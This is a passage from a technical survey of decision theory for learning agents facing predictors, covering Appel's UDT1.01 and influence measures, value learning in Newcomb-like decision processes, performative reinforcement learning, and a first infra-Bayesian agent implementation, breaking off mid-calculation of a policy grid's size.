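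The third count builds on Appel's suggestion that an agent could estimate the off-branch value without knowing its whole plan. An early version of the agent estimates only how much each later action helps overall, without working out which situations it affects. This takes one number for each action at each later history. An agent that makes these estimates at every history it passes through stores 2 · (31 + 15 + 7 + 3 + 1) = 114 numbers over five steps.

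This is still exponential in the horizon, since each extra step doubles the list. Appel notes that grouping similar histories into polynomially many classes would make the description polynomial, but he knows of no principled way to choose the groups. The list also leaves out how actions combine. Its entries describe the effects of small changes to one default policy, and the agent must estimate them again if that policy changes much.

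### The Surprise Game

Appel uses the Surprise Game to show that locally affine probabilities do not guarantee affine expected utility. The agent can accept a safe reward of 0.5 or fight a monster. Fighting earns 1 if the monster is unprepared and 0 if it is prepared. If the agent fights with probability *p*, the monster is also prepared with probability *p*.

Both steps are affine in *p*, but the agent wins only if it fights and the monster is unprepared, so its expected utility contains a product:

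0.5(1 − *p*) + *p*(1 − *p*) = −*p*² + 0.5*p* + 0.5.

Never fighting earns 0.5 and always fighting earns 0. The best policy fights with probability 1/4 and earns 0.5625. The game has the same structure as the absent-minded driver problem, where one probability also enters the payoff twice.

The probability of a complete history is a product of *n* next-observation probabilities. If each one is affine in the action probabilities, expected utility is a polynomial in them of degree at most *n*. This limit on the degree rules out some of the worst environments. With two actions, a polynomial that is 1 for one deterministic policy and 0 for all the others must contain the product of the action probabilities at every history. At horizon 5 that product has degree 31, so no locally affine environment can reward exactly one policy there. By a standard fact about such polynomials, if any deterministic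 policy has nonzero expected utility, at least one in 2^*n* of them does. That is one in 32 at horizon 5 and one in 1,024 at horizon 10, so a random search soon finds a policy with nonzero expected utility.

Finding the best policy remains NP-hard even under the strong condition. The proof adapts the game built from a 3-SAT formula with 100 variables and 400 clauses. The environment tosses a coin. On heads, it shows the agent the name of a variable, and the agent answers "true" or "false". On tails, it draws a clause and reveals its predictions of the agent's answers to the three variables, one at a time. The agent earns 1 if the predicted answers satisfy the clause. Each prediction is "true" with the probability that the agent would give that answer, so every step is affine and depends on at most one action. A deterministic policy still earns, on average, half the fraction of clauses it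 satisfies, so the best policy solves MAX-3SAT. The whole game takes 13 binary observations.

Products of probabilities also appear in ordinary environments, where backward induction handles them because each action matters only on the branch where the agent takes it. The products therefore do not cause the difficulty by themselves. The 3-SAT game is hard because one answer affects many branches, and the best answer differs from branch to branch.

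### Following the gradient

Appel therefore proposes gradient ascent instead of searching for the global optimum. The agent starts with a guess about its whole policy, works out whether taking each action slightly more often would raise expected utility, adjusts the policy and repeats. In the Surprise Game, the slope is 0.5 − 2*p*. An agent that starts at *p* = 0 and changes *p* by a tenth of the slope each time moves to 0.05, then 0.09, and reaches about 0.22 after ten steps.

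In a locally affine environment, each gradient step takes far less computation than an exhaustive search. The agent can calculate all the next-observation probabilities with one multiplication for each pair of histories, which is about a million multiplications at horizon 10. Standard methods compute the full gradient in a small multiple of that time, so a computer that performs a billion multiplications per second needs a few milliseconds per step. At horizon 20, the multiplications alone take the same computer about 18 minutes per step.

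The cost of stopping at a local optimum depends on the problem. In the game that pays 10 for two A answers, 1 for two B answers and 0 otherwise, let *p* and *q* be the probabilities of answering A on heads and on tails. Expected utility is

10*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*).

Raising either *p* or *q* helps only if the other exceeds 1/11. With small steps, an agent that starts with *p* + *q* below 2/11 ends up answering B both times and earns a tenth of what it could. If the starting point is uniformly random, this happens about 1.7 percent of the time. Increasing the B reward, while keeping it below 10, makes this outcome more likely.

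Appel expects gradient ascent to do well in practice because a policy has so many probabilities to adjust. He points to neural networks, which gradient methods train successfully without a guarantee of finding the best result. The experiments by Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues give some support for this expectation on small problems, but the example they constructed rules out a general guarantee.

He also suggests a cruder rule that needs only one gradient. The agent estimates its own policy and takes the action that it would most benefit from taking slightly more often. In the Surprise Game, it fights if it thinks its probability of fighting is below 1/4 and plays safe if it thinks the probability is higher. Holding either belief firmly would make it false, because the agent would then always fight or always play safe. An agent with good beliefs about itself should therefore keep its estimate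 close to 1/4, unsure which side it will land on, and fight about a quarter of the time, which gives it the benefit of randomizing without random numbers.

This only works if the monster can't predict the agent better than the agent predicts itself. If the monster foresaw each decision, it would be prepared for every fight. The agent would then earn 0.75 · 0.5 = 0.375 on average, less than the 0.5 it gets by never fighting.

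The one-gradient rule can also make a bad belief come true. In the game with two A or two B answers, an agent that expects to answer B both times does so.

### Influence and early commitments

An updateless agent acts on the judgement it had at the start, when it knew least. Appel uses influence measures to study whether early mistakes can bind it forever. The influence of history *h*′ on history *h* is the absolute value of *m*_*h*(*h*′). An influence of 0.03 means switching the action at *h*′ changes the probability of the next observation after *h* by three percentage points. The influence measure of *h* lists these values for every *h*′.

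Suppose the agent's prior includes an environment that rewards one complete policy and punishes any departure from it. The agent may keep believing that deviating would have made things go badly at the start, since no later observation can refute this. Near the required policy, the locally affine approximation assigns every history a large influence. If a single deviation turns certain success into certain failure, the influences sum to 31 at horizon 5.

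Strong local affineness excludes such cases because, unlike the weak condition, it bounds the total influence on *h*. To make observation 1 after *h* as likely as possible, the agent takes action 1 wherever *m*_*h*(*h*′) is positive and action 0 wherever it is negative. The opposite policy makes the observation as unlikely as possible. The difference between the two probabilities is the sum of all the influences on *h*, so this sum is at most 1.

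Appel then offers a rule of thumb for when early beliefs control a decision. The agent mainly acts to make its current situation go well if the probability of reaching *h*′ is much larger than the influence of *h*′ on the first observation, and to make its starting situation go well if the influence is larger. We can say the agent defers to its first self at every history where influence is at least as large as probability. The probabilities of these histories sum to at most the total influence, so under the strong condition the agent expects to defer at most once.

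The agent can defer often on an unlikely path even when that average is low. Suppose a fair coin comes up heads nine times in a row, and each of the ten histories along the way, starting with the empty one, has an influence of 0.1 on the first observation. The histories' probabilities fall from 1 to 1/512, and influence exceeds probability from the fourth head onwards. The agent therefore defers in six of its ten decisions on this path, although the expected number of these deferrals before the tosses is only 63/512, or about 0.12.

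For an agent that acts forever, Appel proposes a stronger requirement. Let *h*_*i* be the first *i* observations of an infinite history and μ(*h*_*i*) the probability of seeing them. For every infinite history and every early situation *b*, he asks that

(1/*n*) · Σ *m*_*b*(*h*_*i*)/μ(*h*_*i*), summed over *i* from 0 to *n*,

approach 0 as *n* grows, where *m*_*b* here means influence without its sign. The agent would then defer to any given early self in a vanishing share of its decisions. Total influence could even be infinite under this requirement, as long as it is spread thinly enough.

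The rule of thumb leaves out influence on later observations. Every history has its own influence measure, and the effect on expected utility through history *b* is at most μ(*b*) · *m*_*b*(*h*′) when utilities lie between 0 and 1. An agent that weighed all past effects would have to add these up.

### Observations outside the plan

So far we have assumed that the agent knows how its actions affect every situation. A real agent would have to work this out, and the results of its calculations also affect what it does. Appel calls an observation plannable if the agent can decide in advance how to respond to it, as with the coin in counterfactual mugging. An unplanned observation is one the agent reacts to without such a plan, such as an estimate it has calculated of how much an action would help.

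The agent could try to plan for the results of its calculations too, but its table of responses would become far larger. If each step brings one yes-or-no result from a calculation as well as one binary observation, a horizon of 5 gives 341 histories instead of 31, and about 4.5 × 10^102 policies instead of 2.1 × 10^9. Choosing among those policies would take further calculations, and the agent would not have planned for their results either.

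Waiting for information also has advantages. If *x* is what the agent will learn and *y* is its action, then

max over *y* of E[*f*(*x*, *y*)] ≤ E[max over *y* of *f*(*x*, *y*)],

where E is the average over *x* and *f* is the utility. Suppose an agent earns 1 for naming whether some digit of π is odd or even. If it treats both as equally likely, committing to an answer now is worth ½, while calculating first is worth 1. But the inequality assumes that the agent's plan doesn't change the probabilities of *x*, and predictors can break this assumption.

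Appel therefore proposes a weaker standard than full updatelessness. An agent may react to unplanned observations in any way, but it should never do worse than it would by committing to an action based only on the plannable ones. It usually meets this standard by thinking longer before it decides, unless its later estimates are predictably wrong or it faces an opponent that can see a commitment made now but can't predict what the agent will decide later.

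### Whose beliefs the algorithm uses

UDT1.01 is Appel's algorithm for combining the two kinds of observation. At each plannable history, it uses the agent's current estimates to find the action that would most improve expected utility if the agent took it slightly more often. Different parts of that calculation use beliefs from different times:

| Effect of the action | Example | Beliefs used |
|---|---|---|
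| Causal, on the agent's own future | Opening a token to keep what is inside | The agent's present beliefs |
| Retrocausal, on the agent's past | Repaying the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker | Those of the past self whose situation the action affects |
| Acausal, on other branches | Paying on tails in counterfactual mugging | Those of the latest self that didn't know which branch would occur |

A fourth part corrects for cases where an early commitment has a special power that the later self would fail to take into account.

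In counterfactual mugging, the agent decides using the beliefs it held just before the toss, because after seeing tails it would no longer value the heads branch. A much earlier version of the agent would have less information and would prefer to leave the decision until later. A version on the heads branch can't commit the agent to any action on tails.

These early beliefs influence the decision but don't fully determine it. Suppose Omega asks for 200 on tails instead of the expected 10. Judged from before the toss, the effect of paying on the heads outcome is worth ½ · 100 = 50, but the payment costs ½ · 200 = 100, so the agent refuses. In Appel's terms, a promise made when one life was at stake need not be kept when the whole world is at stake.

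Appel derived the algorithm by applying the one-gradient rule to the choice of algorithm. At each plannable history, the agent may mix several algorithms for responding to unplanned observations. He argues that adding a little UDT1.01 to any mixture improves expected utility at least as much as adding a little of any other algorithm. His argument relies on assumptions he describes as worryingly strong. According to the contents page of Diffractor's sequence, the algorithm will appear in the eighth of ten posts, but the page lists only the first five.

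### Early beliefs about later questions

UDT1.01 also needs an agent's early selves to answer questions they never considered. There are exponentially many questions of the form "how would this action at that history affect my current expected utility?", so no early self can list all the answers. The fifth post of *UDT1.01* instead treats early beliefs as a program that the agent can query later.

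Counterlogical mugging, a version of counterfactual mugging that replaces the coin with a mathematical fact, shows the difficulty. Omega asks the agent for 10 if the trillionth digit of π is even. If the digit is odd, Omega pays the agent 100, but only if the agent would have paid had it been even. An agent that knows nothing about the digit gives both cases a probability of ½, so a policy of paying has an expected value of 45. If a later self could put unlimited computation into the agent's early beliefs, it would find that the digit is even and refuse to pay. But it would be strange to pay if Omega asked about the third digit, which most people know is 4.

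Appel's compromise gives the early self thinking time proportional to the length of the question. The early self can't calculate the trillionth digit in the time Omega takes to name it, so the agent pays. It can recognize an obviously even number in that time, so in that case the agent keeps its money. A reader objected that what matters is whether the agent trusts that Omega hadn't calculated the digit beforehand and would really have paid, not the amount of computation.

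To provide such beliefs, Appel modifies logical inductors. A logical inductor assigns probabilities to mathematical statements by running a market in which simple programs, called traders, bet on them. In the original design, a bet on one statement can depend on the prices of any others, so the agent can't query one price in isolation. Appel groups statements by length. Traders betting on statements of a given length may look only at the prices of statements of that length or shorter, and must carry their remaining money from each length to the next. The market can then price any statement with a finite calculation.

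This restriction undermines Appel's argument that the algorithm is optimal. In that argument, a trader makes a guaranteed profit whenever the agent misjudges the benefit of switching to another algorithm. The trader must use prices of longer statements about the future to bet on shorter statements about the present, which the floors rule out. He has not resolved this conflict.

Influence measures based on market prices can also be wrong, because a few cents of trading can move a price far from its proper value. Thousands of situations may then appear to have a large influence on the start, which would leave the agent vulnerable to the permanent early commitments that a limit on total influence was meant to prevent. Auctions might help, because a trader would have to put down money for every situation it called important and would soon run out. Appel considers this feasible but has not worked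 out the details.

Beliefs about the distant future remain poor in any case. Traders who bet on very long statements must wait a long time to get their money back, and can't use it to correct other prices in the meantime. Appel is confident that for any constant *c*, the market can price statements up to length *c* · *n* well on day *n*, once *n* is large enough. He expects early beliefs about statements beyond some length to be worthless. The agent can safely ignore those beliefs only if its early selves also expect its actions that far ahead to have almost no influence.

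## Learning action values in Newcomb-like decision processes

UDT1.01 needs beliefs about how an action would affect situations that the agent may never meet. Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards by trial and error, needs no such beliefs. The agent stores an estimate of the reward that follows each action in each state and usually takes the action with the highest estimate, so each decision takes only a few comparisons. But these estimates leave out how the environment reacts to the policy, and an agent that learns them perfectly can still settle on a bad policy.

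### Environments that react to probabilities

In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) study agents that learn action values in Newcomb-like decision processes. These are MDPs in which the next state and the reward may depend not only on the current state and action but also on the agent's policy π, which gives a probability to each action in each state. For example, a cautious self-driving car may do well in a trial where other drivers don't know its habits. Once many such cars are on the road, drivers learn that they can cut in front of them, and journeys take longer.

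Let *q*_π(*a* | *s*) be the expected future reward of taking action *a* in state *s* when the environment reacts to π and the agent follows π afterwards. A value learner estimates this quantity from experience. In Q-learning, a widely used method, the agent takes action *a* in state *s*, receives reward *r*, moves to *s*′ and replaces its old estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*) with

(1 − α) · *Q*(*s*, *a*) + α · [*r* + γ · max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)], with the maximum over next actions *a*′.

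The learning rate α sets how far one experience moves the estimate, and γ discounts later rewards. The agent must try actions that look worse, in case its estimates are wrong. An ε-greedy agent takes the best-looking action with probability 1 − ε and otherwise tries another. A softmax agent favours better-looking actions more strongly as it lowers its temperature parameter.

In the version of Newcomb's problem that Bell and colleagues use, the predictor knows the probability *p* with which the agent takes only the opaque box, and puts 10 in that box with probability *p*. The transparent box holds 5. Taking one box is worth 10*p* on average and taking both is worth 10*p* + 5, so the policy earns

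*p* · 10*p* + (1 − *p*) · (10*p* + 5) = 5 + 5*p*.

| Probability of taking one box | Value of one box | Value of both boxes | Reward of the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 15 | 10 |
| ½ | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

Taking both boxes looks better by 5 in every row. A value learner that converges therefore takes both and earns 5 per round, half of what it could earn.

The failure depends on the predictor knowing only the agent's action probabilities. If it foresaw the action itself, the problem would be equivalent to an ordinary environment, and a value learner would take one box. Bell and colleagues consider their version more realistic for AI, because others may be able to read a program's action probabilities from its source code without knowing which action it will draw.

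### Ratifiable policies

A policy is strongly ratifiable if, in every state, it takes only actions with the highest *q*_π. The term comes from the philosophical doctrine that a decision is rational only if the acts it selects look best given that decision. Bell and colleagues prove that if a value learner's policy converges, the limit is strongly ratifiable on the states the agent visits infinitely often.

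The theorem assumes that the agent takes a best-looking action with a probability that approaches 1, and that if its policy converges, its estimates converge to the true values for the limit policy. Q-learning meets the second condition if the agent never stops exploring, its learning rates are suitable, and the environment's transitions and rewards change continuously with the policy's probabilities. The idea of the proof is that if the limit policy kept taking an inferior action, the estimates would eventually reflect the difference and the agent would switch. Continuity also guarantees that a best policy and a ratifiable policy both exist, though they may differ.

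In counterfactual mugging, refusing is the only ratifiable policy, although always paying earns 45 more on average. On tails, the agent values refusing 10 higher than paying, whatever its policy is. More experience doesn't change this, because the 100 arrives on heads, where the agent has no choice to make, so it never raises the estimate for paying. Rewards from later games don't help either, because the agent expects the same future policy whichever action it takes now.

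An agent that stops exploring only has to meet a weaker condition, that the actions it keeps taking all have equal values. Every deterministic policy meets this condition, including taking one box. An agent could therefore settle permanently on taking one box, but only if it stopped trying both boxes before its estimates showed that taking both had a higher value.

If the other player uses the same policy as the agent, a policy is ratifiable exactly when it is a Nash equilibrium for both to follow it. There may be several such policies. Suppose two copies of the agent each receive 2 if both choose A, 1 if both choose B, and 0 otherwise. Always choosing A, always choosing B, and choosing A with probability 1/3 are all ratifiable, and their expected payoffs to each copy are 2, 1 and 2/3 respectively.

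### Agents that never settle

In Death in Damascus, a problem from a 1976 paper by Allan Gibbard and William Harper, the agent can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo. Death knows the agent's policy and goes to Damascus with the same probability *d* with which the agent stays there. Surviving is worth 10 and dying is worth 0. Staying is therefore worth 10(1 − *d*), fleeing is worth 10*d*, and the policy is worth 20*d*(1 − *d*). Tossing a fair coin is the best policy, worth 5, and the only ratifiable one.

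In the Death in Damascus problem, an ε-greedy agent can't learn to choose each city with probability 1/2, because it always gives one city a probability of 1 − ε. It stays until staying looks worse, then flees until fleeing looks worse, and keeps alternating. Spending half its days in each city doesn't help, because Death predicts its current policy. With ε = 0.01, the agent earns 20 · 0.99 · 0.01, or about 0.2 a day.

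Without continuity, there may be no ratifiable policy. If Death always goes to the city that the agent is more likely to choose, and to Damascus in a tie, the agent would always do better in the other city. But if the agent switches to that city for certain, Death switches too.

Bell and colleagues tested softmax agents on a version in which meeting Death in Aleppo still pays 5. If the agent flees with probability *x*, fleeing is worth 10 − 5*x* and staying is worth 10*x*. The two are equal at *x* = 2/3, which is the only ratifiable policy and also the best one, worth about 6.67. The temperature in round *n* was *n*^(−α), so a larger α meant faster cooling. They counted a run as a success if the estimate for Aleppo was at least 5.5 after 5,000 rounds, since an agent that always fled would have an estimate near 5. They did 20,000 runs for most values of α and 510,000 for values between 0.5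 and 0.55. The agents reliably found the mixed policy when the temperature fell slowly enough.

Lowering the softmax temperature slowly doesn't always make an agent converge. The paper also describes a game with three actions, the Repellor Problem, whose only ratifiable policy takes each action equally often. Near that policy, the environment adds a bonus that is largest for the action the agent takes most, so the agent takes it even more often and moves away from the policy. Bell and colleagues prove that a softmax agent whose temperature falls to zero will almost surely fail to converge in this game if it explores forever and uses the same learning rate for all actions.

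The last test is rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who has the same action probabilities as the agent. A win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −10. The agent wins with probability *m* and loses with the same probability, so its policy earns −9*m* on average. Always playing rock leads only to draws and earns 0, the highest possible average, but it isn't ratifiable because paper would beat that opponent. The only ratifiable policy plays each action a third of the time. This maximizes *m* at 1/3, so the policy earns −3, less than any other policy.

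In this game, an agent is better off if it never converges. In five runs with ε = 0.01, the ε-greedy agents kept switching between actions, staying with each one for longer and longer. Between switches their policy is almost deterministic, so they lose only about 0.09 per round. Bell and colleagues conjecture that slowly cooled softmax agents don't converge either.

### A button the agent should leave alone

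Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues (2021), in *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how standard algorithms perform when the environment can simulate the agent. In one of their games, a button appears on a quarter of all turns. Pushing it earns 1 and leaving it alone costs 1. On the other turns, the environment simulates what the agent would do if there were a button, and the agent loses 1 if it would push and earns 1 if it would not. An agent that pushes with probability *p*, in reality and in simulation, earns

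¼ · (2*p* − 1) + ¾ · (1 − 2*p*) = ½ − *p*

per turn. The best policy never pushes, yet whenever the agent sees a button, pushing pays 2 more than not pushing. The table gives the average rewards over 100,000 steps, and the value of *p* that would produce each of them.

| Algorithm | Average reward per turn | Corresponding *p* |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | −0.449 | 0.95 |
| DQN | −0.467 | 0.97 |
| A2C | −0.498 | 1.00 |
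| PPO | −0.242 | 0.74 |

DQN is Q-learning with a neural network in place of the table of values. A2C and PPO adjust the policy directly, but they still evaluate an action by the rewards that follow it. All four did worse than an agent that pushes at random half the time, which would earn 0.

### Retraining until the policy stops changing

Developers often collect data under one policy, compute a better policy from the data, and deploy that one next. *Performative Prediction* (2020) analysed this cycle for predictive models that change the data they predict. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2022) extends the analysis to agents whose policy changes the rewards and transitions of an MDP.

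An agent can aim for a performatively stable policy or a performatively optimal one. A stable policy is the best policy for the environment it brings about. An optimal policy earns the most when each policy is evaluated in the environment it brings about, as updateless choice requires. A policy is optimal in a fixed MDP exactly when it takes only the highest-valued actions, so stability amounts to ratifiability in every state.

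Their example has one state and two actions. If the agent takes the first action with probability θ, the reward is ½ − *c*θ for the first action and ½ + *c*θ for the second, where *c* is a small positive number. Always taking the second action is stable and gives a reward of ½ per step. Taking the first action a quarter of the time gives an average of ½ + *c*/8, because it raises the reward for the second.

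Retraining may not reach even a stable policy. In Death in Damascus, it alternates between the two cities forever. To guarantee convergence, Mandal and colleagues add a penalty of strength λ that makes the agent spread its visits more evenly over states and actions. They also assume limits ε_*r* and ε_*p* on how fast rewards and transition probabilities change with the agent's behaviour. With *S* states, retraining converges if

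λ > 12 · *S*^(3/2) · (2ε_*r* + 5*S* · ε_*p*)/(1 − γ)⁴.

If λ is twice this threshold and γ = 0.9, the agent's visit frequencies come within a distance of 0.01 of the stable ones after only 31 rounds. But with ten states, two actions and both limits at 0.001, λ must exceed 197,000. The penalty is then at least 490,000, while total discounted reward is at most 10 if no single reward exceeds 1, so the agent would almost ignore its rewards.

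The condition is sufficient but not necessary. In a simulated grid where other agents could override the learner's moves, retraining with λ = 1 failed when those agents reacted abruptly to the learner's policy. When they reacted more smoothly, retraining converged once λ was large enough.

The stable policy is close to the optimal one if the environment barely reacts to the policy. Mandal and colleagues bound the difference in reward, but the bound is loose. In the example with ten states, ignoring constants, it falls below 1 only when the sensitivity is below about 2 × 10^−10. Two 2024 papers extend this work, still with stability as the goal. *Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process* (Mandal and Radanović, 2024) extends the method to processes with many states, and *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (2024) covers environments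 that take time to adapt.

*Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, 2026) removes the limits on how the environment reacts. In each episode, the learner draws a policy at random from a mixture. The mixture only has to be locally stable, meaning that no small change helps on average if the environment's reactions stay fixed. After *T* rounds, the gain still available from such a change is at most √(*S* · ln *A*/(2*T*))/(1 − γ)² for *S* states and *A* actions. With ten states, two actions and γ = 0.9, about 35,000 rounds bring this bound below 1.

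Stability against large changes is harder to achieve. Mandal constructs an environment in which every mixture can be improved by some large change. But both kinds of stability are defined by comparing policies without accounting for how the environment would react to the new one. In the version of Newcomb's problem with prizes of 10 and 5, the only stable mixture always takes both boxes.

### Reaching the best policy

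To find the best policy, the agent has to account for how the environment reacts to its policy. In counterfactual mugging, raising the probability of paying changes expected utility at a rate of −½ · 10 = −5 through the payment and ½ · 100 = 50 through Omega's reaction. Value learning and retraining account only for the −5 from the payment. In *Performative Policy Gradient*, Basu, Das and colleagues (2025) derive a gradient for policies that change their environment and use it in a learning algorithm designed to find the optimal policy instead of a stable one.

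In *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, Chen and Huang (2025) estimate the gradient by testing whole policies. The agent shifts all its action probabilities slightly in a random direction, then in the opposite direction, and measures the total reward of each resulting policy in the environment that policy brings about. In counterfactual mugging, paying with probability 0.6 earns 27 and paying with probability 0.4 earns 18. Dividing the difference of 9 by the 0.2 gap in probability gives the correct slope of 45.

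This method needs on the order of 1/η⁴ policy evaluations to come within η of the optimum, ignoring a logarithmic factor, so halving the error takes about 16 times as many. The guarantee requires that the environment react smoothly and that every policy visit every state often enough. The agent must also receive a bonus for randomizing that is large enough to outweigh the environment's reaction. In Chen and Huang's simulation, their method earned more than repeated retraining.

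An entropy bonus makes the search easier but changes which policy counts as best. In the example where two copies each receive 2 if both choose A and 1 if both choose B, choosing A with probability *p* earns each copy 2*p*² + (1 − *p*)² on average, and gradient ascent leads to B from any start below 1/3. Adding 1.5 times the policy's entropy, a measure of its randomness, gives the objective a single peak at *p* ≈ 0.91, which gradient ascent reaches from any start. But that policy earns only 1.66 instead of 2.

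The same trade-off applies to the game built from a 3-SAT formula, where each variable's name is a state and the predictor sets the reward according to the policy. Unless randomized algorithms can solve NP-hard problems quickly, a bonus strong enough for the guarantee must sometimes move the optimum away from the best assignment.

### One value per action or one per policy

With two actions and two observations, a value learner that treats each history as a state stores 62 action values at horizon 5 and 2,046 at horizon 10. Bell and colleagues note that some earlier work assigns values to policies instead of actions. Such a learner converges to the best policy among those it considers, but a full table of policy values has 2^31 entries at horizon 5 and 2^1023 at horizon 10.

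The table of action values stays small because it leaves out how the environment reacts to the policy, and this omission is also why an agent that uses the table refuses to pay Omega.

Bell and colleagues still expect practical methods to build on action values, because the techniques are well developed and most real environments respond mainly to an agent's actions, with only some parts responding to its policy. They also mention a neural network that takes a policy as input and predicts its reward. Such a network could be far smaller than a table of all policies, but the agent would still have to search for the policy with the highest predicted reward.

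## The first implemented infra-Bayesian agent

An agent can avoid the value learner's mistake by scoring whole policies, which takes little computation if it has only a few to compare. In May 2026, Aryal and colleagues described an agent that does this, in a paper they revised in August. They call it the first proof-of-concept implementation of infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning. The agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem when the predictor is accurate enough. It handles only problems with a single decision point, and its search would become very slow with more.

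### What the agent stores

The agent scores policies with affine evaluators. Under a given policy, an evaluator has a weight *m*(*x*) for each possible outcome *x* and a constant *b*, and its score is

*b* + Σ *m*(*x*) · *U*(*x*), summed over all outcomes *x*.

An ordinary environment is an evaluator whose weights are probabilities and whose constant *b* is 0. After an observation, the infra-Bayesian update keeps weight only on outcomes that are still possible and adds the off-branch value to *b*. The agent's belief is a set of evaluators, and the agent uses the lowest score from the set.

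Such a set can be infinite. One of the paper's tests is a bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options, called arms, that give random rewards. Arm 1 gives a reward of 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and arm 2 gives a reward of 1 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. The possible pairs of probabilities fill a square, but the agent needs only its four corners. Every other pair is a weighted average of the corners, so its score is the same weighted average of their scores and can't be lower than the lowest of them.

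These corners are extremal points of the set, meaning evaluators that are not averages of others. The agent stores only extremal points, and drops any that can never score below some other member. More reward is always better here, so the corner with probabilities 0.3 and 0.4 gives the lowest score for every policy. The agent therefore chooses arm 2, which guarantees an average reward of 0.4.

Updating creates no new extremal points because the update is linear. Suppose one evaluator gives an arm a 0.3 chance of paying in each round, another gives it a 0.7 chance, and a third is an equal mixture of the two. The arm pays in the first round. If the agent values only a second payment, and the branch without a first payment is worth nothing, the updated scores are 0.3 · 0.3 = 0.09 and 0.7 · 0.7 = 0.49. The mixture scores 0.29, halfway between them.

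An average of evaluators thus remains the same average of the updated evaluators, and an evaluator the agent left out can't become the worst case later. The agent only has to update the evaluators it stores. Their number may fall, for example if two become identical, but it never rises. Rescaling the scores afterwards doesn't change this, because it affects every evaluator in the same way.

The agent also compresses its bandit history by recording only the number of pulls and payments for each arm. A hundred pulls of one arm can produce 2^100 sequences of results, but only 101 different totals. The agent can ignore the order of the results because the rounds are independent and their order carries no information. In a longer interaction with a predictor, the order of observations may matter, and the agent may need a separate policy entry for each sequence.

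### Choosing from a list of policies

Before acting, the agent replaces the continuous range of randomized policies with a finite list of candidates. With two actions, the list could contain the probabilities 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1 for the first action. At each step, the agent does the following:

- It scores every candidate by the lowest value that any evaluator gives it.
- It selects the candidate with the highest score and draws an action from it.
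- It passes both the policy and the action to the environment, so that a simulated predictor can react to the policy.
- It updates its evaluators on the resulting observation.

The evaluators can depend on the candidate policy, so the agent can score each policy in the environment that policy would produce, without a separate environment for every possible prediction. It doesn't need the Nirvana trick, so it can consider randomized policies without favoring them for their chance of contradicting a prediction.

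### Newcomb's problem with a fallible predictor

In the paper's version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box holds 1 dollar and the opaque box holds either 10 dollars or nothing.

| Agent's choice | Predictor expects one box | Predictor expects two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| One box | 10 | 0 |
| Two boxes | 11 | 1 |

Let *p* be the probability with which the agent takes one box, and let α, between 0.5 and 1, be the predictor's accuracy. The predictor expects one box with probability

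*p*(2α − 1) + (1 − α).

At α = 1 this equals *p*, and at α = 0.5 it is ½ whatever the agent's policy. The opaque box is worth ten times this probability, and taking both boxes adds 1 dollar with probability 1 − *p*. The expected reward is therefore

10 · [*p*(2α − 1) + 1 − α] + 1 − *p* = 11 − 10α + *p*(20α − 11).

The reward rises with *p* if 20α exceeds 11, so the agent should take one box when α is above 0.55 and both boxes when it is below. At 0.55, every policy earns 5.5 dollars on average.

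| Accuracy | Always one box | Always two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 6 |
| 0.55 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| 0.75 | 7.5 | 3.5 |
| 1 | 10 | 1 |

Aryal and colleagues averaged the results over 1,000 episodes and found that the agent consistently chose the best policy and switched policies at the predicted accuracy. Counterfactual mugging with stakes of 10 and 100 has the same accuracy threshold, because the agent also gives up a tenth of the prize in that problem.

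In this test, the agent starts with the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, and makes no updates. Each policy therefore has a single expected reward, so taking the worst case makes no difference, and the agent compares policies as UDT1.1 does. A value learner would move towards taking both boxes, the only ratifiable choice, and earn about 1 dollar against a perfect predictor instead of 10. But the value learner has to discover its rewards by trial and error, without the infra-Bayesian agent's prior knowledge of how the predictor responds.

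Aryal and colleagues argue that their agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem for the right reason, whereas an evidential agent does so because it misrepresents the problem's causal structure. Newcomb's problem can't test this claim because both agents make the same choice, though XOR blackmail could.

The expected reward is linear in *p*, so the best policy is always at one end of the range, and a list containing only *p* = 0 and *p* = 1 would have been enough. The paper also reports optimal behaviour in a coordination game and in Death in Damascus, including an asymmetric version. Some of these problems require randomization. In the asymmetric version that Bell and colleagues tested, the best policy is to flee with probability 2/3, which earns about 6.67. A list in steps of 0.1 doesn't contain 2/3, but its closest entry, 0.7, earns 6.65. A coarse list can therefore work well when there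 is only one probability to choose.

In one bandit test, the better-paying arm carried a small risk of losing 1,000 in nearly all worlds. The infra-Bayesian agent and a Bayesian agent with an accurate prior both had a catastrophe rate of 4 percent, compared with 65 percent for a Bayesian agent that expected the risk in only 1 percent of worlds. When the risk was present in only 1 percent of worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent's caution gave it a median regret of 39.6, compared with 0.4 for a Bayesian agent with an accurate prior.

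### Counterfactual mugging as a single decision

Counterfactual mugging fits the agent's format if it chooses a policy before the coin toss. Averaging over the coin gives a payoff for each combination of policy and prediction:

| Agent's policy | Omega expects payment | Omega expects refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Pay on tails | ½ · 100 − ½ · 10 = 45 | −½ · 10 = −5 |
| Refuse on tails | ½ · 100 = 50 | 0 |

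If Omega's predicted probability of payment equals the agent's actual probability *x* of paying, the expected utility is again 45*x*. A list of 11 candidates includes *x* = 1, so the agent finds the updateless policy with 11 evaluations.

If the agent instead chooses after seeing tails, it must calculate and include the off-branch value of heads, 50*x*, for each candidate. Aryal and colleagues' tests don't combine updating with a predictor. Their Newcomb-like model depends on the policy but involves no updating, while their bandit tests use the update but have no predictor.

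### The cost of a policy grid

With several decision points, the agent must choose a probability at each one, and its list becomes a grid of all combinations. With *g* values at each of *N* histories, there are *g*^*N* candidates. For 11 values and 10 histories, this gives

11^10 = 25,937,424,601,

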